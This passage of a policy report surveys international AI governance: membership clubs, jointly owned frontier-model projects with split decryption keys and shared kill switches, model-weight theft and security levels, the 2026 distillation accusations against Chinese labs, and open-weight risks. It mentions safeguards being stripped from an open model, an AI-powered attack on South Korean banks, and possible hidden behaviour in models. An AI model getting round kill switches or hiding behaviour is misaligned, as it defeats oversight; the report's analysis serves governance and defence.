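| International AI Organization | Any state that earns certification | Oversight standards and import bans | Sales of AI-related goods to members, and possibly chips |
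| Amodei's entente | Democracies, then countries that support them | Political support for the coalition | AI benefits and chips |
| Superintelligence halt | All states, under American and Chinese leadership | Limits on training, chips and research | Chips and trade, with disruption as a last resort |
| WAICO | All states, with the Council's approval | Annual contributions | A vote and the organisation's services |
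| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing beyond existing UN duties | Not applicable |

Supporters of clubs can point to the last column. Countries have little reason to accept burdensome rules if they get the same benefits without them. Clubs can also start with the few governments that control chips and models, without waiting for nearly 200 states to agree.

Critics reply that the founders will write the rules to suit themselves. Guterres made the political objection in Shanghai: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." An excluded country that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to develop its own AI companies and experts, so it may never become powerful enough to change the rules. The UN scientific panel argues that countries have unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as unequal access to it.

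Legitimacy also has practical value for a club. Smugglers can move chips through non-member countries, and models can leak from those countries. Governments that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to spend money catching smugglers. The United States is paying for a trial program in Panama because customs officers there can check shipments that American officials cannot.

Open membership does not guarantee equal influence, however. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state, China, devised and has so far carried out. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China is far ahead of most other members in AI. A small country might have a vote in WAICO and still depend on Chinese companies for its AI models.

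The trade-off between inclusion and bargaining power can be expressed in a simple model. Let *V* be the value to a country of the AI that a club offers, *W* the value of the best AI it can get without joining, and *C* the cost of following the club's rules. Leaving aside politics and the risk of accidents, the country gains by joining when

*V* − *W* > *C*.

Suppose that *V* is 10 and *C* is 3. If the country can download an open-weight model worth 6, the club offers it an extra 4, which is more than *C*, so it joins. If a new open-weight model is worth 8, the club offers only an extra 2, and the country stays out. A Chinese developer can therefore weaken an American-led club by publishing a better model, even if its government never tries to weaken the club. Tanner and colleagues report that companies are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable.

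WAICO has a more severe version of the same problem. If it mainly offers open-weight models, non-members can use them too, so *V* equals *W* and the organisation cannot use the models to persuade anyone to accept a burdensome rule. To gain bargaining power, it would have to offer something it can withhold, such as computing time or engineers.

A club could combine the two approaches by giving every country a basic service and reserving better models for members. How much it can give away depends on how much its rules demand. If members' access is worth 10 to a country and following the rules means a loss of 3, the free service can be worth almost 7 and joining is still worthwhile. If the rules require the country to abandon a national AI programme, a loss of 8, the free service must be worth less than 2. Generous universal access is therefore compatible with modest rules, but it leaves a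 club little to bargain with when it wants a country to stop developing AI.

The club can give poorer countries a vote without reducing what it can withhold. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to lead in defining the benefits, and Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on the organisation's board for states without frontier AI. Scher and colleagues favour a small council because it can respond quickly. Their case is strongest for emergencies, such as the discovery of a secret training run, and much weaker for deciding which hospitals and schools should get computing time, where a few weeks of discussion would do little harm.

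## Joint ownership of a frontier model by several countries

Members of the clubs described so far would get access to AI that somebody else owns. Countries that own a model jointly have to divide the cost, the votes, the returns, and physical control of the weights and chips.

A country that co-owns a frontier model pays part of the training cost before anybody knows how good the model will be, whereas a customer pays for the answers it uses. In exchange, the co-owner gets a say in what the project trains and releases, and a share of the profit from selling access to others. It may also hold part of the infrastructure, such as a data centre on its own territory, or part of the key that decrypts the weights. An agreement can grant some of these rights without the others, so a country could collect a tenth of a project's profits and still be powerless if the host country took the project over.

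### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

The most detailed plan for several countries to own a frontier model jointly is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work.

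In April 1961, just after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion was a global satellite system. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions and technical data.

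Votes depended on use, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed partners with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, so European governments could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

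Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had obtained its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Those systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

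The United States could have built the satellite network alone, since it had a long technical lead and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Forethought attributes the US decision to share the network mainly to the Cold War. The US government wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have made it less impressive. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. If it had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private network serving mainly rich countries.

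Intelsat shows that a dominant country may accept partners when their participation is part of its goal. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because the United States depends on allies more than it did in the 1960s, particularly for chips made in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands. But a partner leaving Intelsat could not take a copy of the satellites, so the United States could share decisions without risking the technology in orbit. Armed forces also had their own classified satellites, whereas the same AI model could be used by both hospitals and armies.

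A promise to renegotiate might also be worth less to partners in an AI project than it was to Intelsat's partners, who could safely wait nine years for better terms because little that happened in those years was irreversible. If the first years of an AI project gave the United States a permanent lead, its partners would have nothing to bargain with by the time terms were renegotiated.

### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

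MacAskill drew on this history to draft a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposed project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. A large lead over competitors would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

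Five of the nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. To make it easier for China to join later, Taiwan would not be a founding member, though it could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

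| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other investors, including countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved, and to accept checks that such models could not automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but observed the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap, restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

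Half of the 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing would be split equally among them and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026 per cent from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 per cent. These countries would presumably pay nothing for their shares, so the investors holding the other 90 per cent would cover the whole cost. On a $100 billion project, the United States would pay about $58 billion and the other eight founders together about $17 billion.

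Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and limiting what goals developers may give it. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together hold 67 per cent (52 + 15), just over two-thirds, so almost any founder's refusal would block a major decision unless another investor made up the difference. The United States would need 14.7 of its partners' 48 percentage points, or about 31 per cent of their votes. It needed about the same share for important decisions in Intelsat, where the figure was 12.5 of its partners' 39.9 points.

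But not all the equity would carry votes, because companies and individuals could own shares without voting. If they hold *x* per cent of the equity, the American share of the vote is

52 / (100 − *x*).

This reaches two-thirds when *x* is 22. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could win any vote alone. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so the partners could lose their only formal check on the United States if private investors bought enough shares.

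Forethought gives several reasons why the United States might join. Partners would contribute money and researchers, and the chip-producing countries could promise the United States priority access to chips or threaten to withhold them. Such threats would be drastic, but governments might consider them if they believed that AGI was close and that exclusion would leave them powerless.

### Splitting the key and sharing the off switch

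A government that hosts most of a project's chips could ignore the project's votes and seize the data centres. To prevent this, Forethought proposes putting half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that decrypting them would require at least six of the nine founders.

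A newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for the division. The simplest way to use it is to encrypt the weights with one secret number, the key, and then split the key. If the key were just cut into nine pieces, losing one piece would make the model useless, and each piece would reveal some of the digits. Shamir's method uses geometry to avoid both problems.

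Suppose that the key is 7 and that any two holders should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders instead of two, replace the line with a curve

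*y* = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *S* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Six points determine this curve, but five leave every value of *S* possible. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic, so that the size of a share gives no hint either.) Whoever creates the key must delete the original, unless the founders generate it jointly.

If six of nine founders must agree to decrypt the model, any four can block decryption, because only five would remain. The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity but counts as one founder under this rule. It would need five others to decrypt the model, and any six of the others could decrypt it without US agreement.

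The split key protects the model while it is stored. But chips need the decrypted weights to run it, and whoever controls the machines might copy them. If each founder has a 5 per cent chance of having its share of the key stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves collect at least six shares that year is about one in 900,000. If the decrypted model runs at nine sites, each with the same independent 5 per cent risk of theft, the chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is 37 per cent.

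Training has the same weakness, because the chips work on the weights for weeks before there is a finished model to lock away. The founders would also need the protected processors used in hosted deployment. The split key would be most useful for a finished model that the founders had not yet agreed to deploy, and for backup copies.

If a kill switch works by sending a data centre a stop signal, the host country can cut the cable and keep the data centre running. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a better design, in which several countries regularly send the data centre signed messages and it runs only while enough of them arrive, so cutting the cable shuts it down. If any six of nine countries should be able to stop the machines, the data centre must require four messages, since only three arrive when six countries stay silent.

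With enough time, a host country could still remove the kill switches or move the chips, and the switches would not affect a copy of the model running elsewhere. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the other founders could destroy half of the project's computing power, but the United States would keep its half.

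### Middle powers building without the United States

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of countries that includes neither AI superpower jointly own a frontier model. The proposal is based on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In the late 1960s no single European company could compete with Boeing, so France and Germany, later joined by the United Kingdom and Spain, pooled money and divided the work. Britain made wings, for example, and Germany made fuselages. Governments also promised to buy the aircraft. Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer, according to *An Airbus for AI* (Public AI, 2025). Public AI's team is trying to start the AI version.

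One proposal is for Canada, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and others to form a "Public AI Company" from existing laboratories and companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. It would pool the expensive first stage of training and sell access to the model through a single API. National companies would then adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes. Each would own and control its adapted version, so members would have far more physical control over the model than most partners in an Intelsat for AGI would.

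The comparison with aircraft is weaker commercially. In the 1960s governments could guarantee demand because airlines were few and often state-owned. A new airliner also stayed competitive for decades. AI developers have hundreds of millions of customers and replace their models every few months. Tan and colleagues report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market even in France in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent worldwide.

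They therefore advise starting with four laboratories rather than twenty. They estimate that ten people could build a first product from existing open-weight models in three months, using about $150,000 worth of computing time. This would test whether the laboratories can cooperate and find customers, but not whether they can train a frontier model. Open releases such as Kimi K3 have since made the first product easier to build, but they also make it harder to persuade a finance ministry to pay for training a frontier model.

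*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues in more detail that these countries could reach the frontier together. It projects that the largest training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster needed for it will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries splitting the cost of the 2028 cluster equally would pay about $2 billion each. The paper adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so the partnership would have to attract some of them back.

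Computing power is the harder problem. By the same paper's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000, nearly fourteen times as many. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, but these may not narrow the gap because American companies are building too. Abecassis and colleagues concede that the partnership could not match American spending soon. They argue that it could compete by using better methods, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and by meeting demand for unusually reliable models.

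Joint ownership would give members a model that no foreign government could withdraw, unlike an imported one. A partnership might therefore be worthwhile even if its model were a year behind those its members could import, if they valued security of supply enough to pay for it. France, Germany and the European Commission have planned a smaller step, a joint non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative due to launch in early 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. Tan and colleagues think non-profit research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products that people use.

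### A single permitted laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a jointly owned institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would ban all other training runs above a set limit. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the Intelsat for AGI treaty. Signatories would enforce the ban through cloud companies and by controlling the supply of chips.

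The consortium would work at one of the world's most secure sites, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded.

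All signatories would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Most would have no access to the internal research. A typical member would own part of the project's output but would neither hold the model nor use it directly. This suits a government that mainly fears an accident, but not one that wants technological independence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

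### Shares in a company

Bostrom's "open global investment" model relies on company law instead of a treaty. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The host would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already buy shares in several companies that develop AI or supply its developers.

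Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to their share of the profits. In one illustration, Bostrom gives each class A share one vote and each class C share 1,000. If a company issued a billion class A shares and a million class C shares, each class would have half the votes, but the class C shares would earn only about 0.1 per cent of the profits. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the company could reserve class C shares for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

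Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and a person with no savings gets nothing directly from either. Taxes and public pension funds could spread the gains further, though most company tax would go to the host country.

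The larger difficulty is that owning shares gives a foreign government no control over the chips. Bostrom argues that wealthy and influential people in the host country would also own shares and would resist a seizure. He also suggests data centres abroad and shared shutdown keys. He accepts that China would probably continue its own programme even if it were a large shareholder, because the United States could still restrict what the company sold abroad.

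| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who has physical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member governments and private investors | The United States, with partners on major questions | Nine founders, through split keys and data centres |
| Airbus for AI | Middle-power governments and companies | The consortium's managers, under their owners | National companies, for their own versions |
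| MAGIC | Signatory governments | The consortium | One guarded site |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | The company, within the host's laws | The company, with possible foreign safeguards |

### Delay, leaks, concentrated power and hold-up

Critics expect a project with many government owners to be slow. Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could keep up with a private company. Tan and colleagues cite the delays that wavering national support caused at ITER, an international fusion project, and Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. They would put managers in charge of commercial decisions, avoid permanent national quotas, and plan for closing the company if it missed its targets.

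Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the Intelsat plan deals with delay by giving partners influence over only a few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States. But those decisions include when to deploy a model, so a developer that releases a new model every three months would need the founders' approval four times a year. The founders could reduce the delay by agreeing on safety tests in advance and letting routine releases go ahead if they pass.

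More owners also create more places from which a model can leak. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection, could prevent espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may directly reduce security. They would invite many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research. Forethought similarly suggests full technical access for a few founders and less for everyone else. Either approach would make joint ownership more like ordinary access for most members. An Airbus for AI would instead put copies in many countries, which is less dangerous while its models are behind the frontier and more dangerous if they catch up.

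A successful project could also become too powerful. MAGIC would have a worldwide monopoly, and the Intelsat plan aims for at least a temporary one. Forethought acknowledges that centralisation could lead to abuse, but compares its plan with a project run by the United States alone, which would have fewer outside checks. The plan looks less favourable when compared with several competing companies under regulation. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will produce AI that does what its developers intend. An Airbus for AI would avoid this problem because it would add a competitor instead of removing any, but it would not slow a race.

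Finally, one owner might hold up the project to extract concessions from the rest. If *n* countries hold shares of a key and *k* must agree to use it, the smallest group that can block the others has

*n* − *k* + 1

members. With nine founders, requiring all nine would let any one of them demand a price for its consent. Requiring three would mean that it took seven to block, but any three could decrypt the model against the wishes of the other six. Six is a compromise, under which neither a single country nor a group of three can obstruct the project.

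That protection covers only the key. The United States could still block every major decision with its 52 per cent of the equity, and the Netherlands could delay shipments of lithography machines. If each founder had a kill switch that worked alone, any of them could threaten to use it. Bostrom's design would remove that last threat by requiring several countries to act together. For disputes over money and schedules, the founders could adopt Intelsat's rule that lowered the required majority after 60 days. They would have more reason to keep the full majority for releasing a model's weights, because a release, unlike a delay, cannot be undone.

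## Copying of shared models

A release of model weights cannot be undone because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so its owner may never notice. A provider that gets its drive back still cannot tell whether the recipient kept copies.

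A capability can escape the terms of a sharing agreement by four routes:

| Route | Arrangements that face it | What the copier gets | What the copier still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | All that keep the weights closed, and more so with every extra site | An exact copy | Chips, later versions, know-how |
| Onward transfer by a lawful recipient | Weight transfer, and joint ownership if members hold copies | An exact copy, perhaps with help in running it | Chips, later versions, most know-how |
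| Distillation | All, because every user receives answers | A similar model, strongest at the tasks the copier asked about | The original weights, and the chips and skills to train a good model |
| Open release | Open release | The weights, with the developer's permission | Chips, and later versions if the developer stops publishing |

Even a model's own developer can run short of chips. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, requests had nearly reached the capacity of Moonshot's computing cluster, and the company stopped accepting new individual subscribers. A thief who copied the model but had a smaller cluster would reach capacity with fewer requests.

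Know-how is harder to take all at once than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, explains that know-how is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads rather than contained in a single file. Someone who has only the weights can run and adapt the model but may be unable to train its successor. However, some of the most useful insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

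### Theft and onward transfer

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels usually used to rate how well a developer protects its model weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title. It counts 38 kinds of attack, including bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

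The leading laboratories do not publish their security levels, so outsiders cannot say exactly where they stand. According to *Security*, some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although the speaker expected that practice to decline. Probably no one has reached level 5. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level, appeared only in May 2026.

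Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security, even though companies want to protect their intellectual property. One likely reason is that a company considers the loss of its own lead but not the damage a stolen model does to everyone else.

If laboratories' security is below level 5, the most capable intelligence services may be able to steal a model whether or not its provider shares it. Sending a copy to an ally with equally good security would then give those services little they couldn't already get. Sending one to a country at level 1 would increase the risk of theft much more, because ordinary criminals could steal it too.

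Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow their theft. A data centre that sends out a million text answers a day, at six kilobytes each, sends six gigabytes in total. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 12 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 167 days to extract one terabyte. The cap would hardly affect users, because text is so small compared with weights. It would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

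None of this protects against a recipient that deliberately passes the weights on. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. A government might have stronger motives for sharing a model, such as getting weapons in exchange or helping an ally that the provider distrusts. The country that received the copy would not be a party to the original agreement.

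Service access and hosted deployment largely prevent recipients from passing a model on, because they never hold weights they can read. Recipients can still resell access, and the answers customers receive are enough to distill the model.

### The distillation disclosures of 2026

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model, the "student", on the answers. The student usually learns more from answers that include the reasoning than from final answers alone. The original model can also grade the student's work, and the developer can use the grades as rewards in training. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

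In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports the still larger figures that Anthropic released in September.

| Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
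|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in the first row, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, the data attached to requests, and information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore keep learning from new versions, which someone with a stolen copy of the weights cannot do.

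Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three American intelligence, cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies, added StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

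Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, another employee, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record if it had distilled, trained and released K3 in the 15 days after Fable came out on 1 July. But Fable had first come out on 9 June, before Anthropic disabled it for almost three weeks. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them.

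China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless, said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on the allegations, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the same Chinese newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Outside researchers also said the claims about K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

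The most detailed evidence is in American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. Its claims are more believable because OpenAI and Google have made similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the agencies' claim about K3.

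In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have combined evidence about several versions of DeepSeek's models.

Moonshot and its accusers may both be partly right. A company can design an original architecture, train a large model on its own data, and then use a competitor's answers to make the model better at programming. Someone would have to train K3 again without Fable's answers to determine how much they contributed to its abilities.

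### How far distillation closes the gap

Small experiments give some idea of what a student model can learn. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, on reasoning from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. It then tested the model on school-level arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH).

| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
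|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from the commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

On the arithmetic problems, almost all of the improvement came from seeing the reasoning. On the harder problems, the student reached 11 per cent with questions and answers alone, and the commercial models' reasoning added at most five points. The untrained model probably scored so badly partly because it had not learned to set out a solution, a skill that distillation can teach quickly. A larger student might have learned more from the same material.

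On a narrow task, distillation can close the gap with the best single frontier model. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tested how well models predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to. It trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate the combined scores of five frontier models. The trained model did as well as the best of the five, within the margin of error, and kept 90 per cent of the advantage of the five combined.

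An earlier student in the same experiment did clearly worse than the best frontier model. Tripling the teacher data barely improved another simple model, but switching to Qwen3-8B made a large difference. A copier therefore benefits most if it starts from a good model, and open release makes such models available to everyone.

Distillation also saves a great deal of compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training an ordinary model with eight billion parameters takes 1.2 million hours on a single AI chip, compared with about 622 hours for a distilled one. That is a saving of more than 99.9 per cent, but the 622 hours cannot include the time spent training the stronger model, and probably exclude most of the distilled model's earlier training.

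A company that wants to build a frontier model still has to do most of the training itself. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 151 billion tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens in the training set Huang mentioned when he explained Moonshot's methods. The copied answers could still matter far out of proportion to their number, because they show how to do difficult work such as programming.

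Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Distillation probably helps a country with its own chips, engineers and data catch up faster on valuable tasks. A country without them can use it to make a good small model for a particular job, but subscribing to a frontier model does not give that country the means to develop one.

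### Open release as universal sharing

An open release shares a model with every country at once, on terms that nobody can reliably enforce. Poorer countries benefit because they pay nothing for the weights, can adapt them to local languages, and do not need the developer's permission to keep using them.

Small models are most useful where money and internet connections are scarce. A model with eight billion parameters needs about eight gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which some ordinary graphics cards have. The distilled model in *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* cost a few hundredths of a cent per document to run. A developer in a rich country could distill one skill, such as checking medical records for errors, into a model of that size, and a clinic could run it offline.

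The risks were a main concern of Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, who published a report on 20 November 2026. They began their investigation in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the full report, the two committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, for a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

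An American developer had reported in September that this model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairs conclude that China's models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

Five months is only slightly less than six, so the evidence for a shorter gap is thin. The larger change is in who can use the capability. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview and watch what they did, but Zhipu can't choose or watch the people who run its model on their own machines. The gap also depends on the task. In July, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to lead the Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on programming websites.

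The chairs also point to South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. Public reports say the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack might have succeeded without DeepSeek, because the attackers might have used another model. But no company could cut off their access to a downloaded copy, as a provider of remote access could have. Banks in poorer countries face the same attackers but have fewer security staff, so the countries that gain most from free models may also be the least protected from attacks that use them.

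### Chinese models in American companies

The House investigation looked at the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash (food delivery) and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The chairs found that companies use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer support, programming and taking inventory, and that none immediately replied to a request for comment.

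Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models power an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the trend to the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Models are in one way harder to deal with, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Replacing it can take months.

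Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of its model that runs on American servers. The chairs worry about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. This problem is separate from dependence and would remain even if China never withheld anything.

Dependence would come from the need for later versions. New Chinese licences require some large companies to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. A company that has built its products around Qwen might then have to pay, switch to another model, or fall behind. The chairs' first recommendation is to build competitive American open-weight models. This would give companies an alternative but also put more capable models beyond anyone's control.

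### What the remedies prevent and what they only reveal

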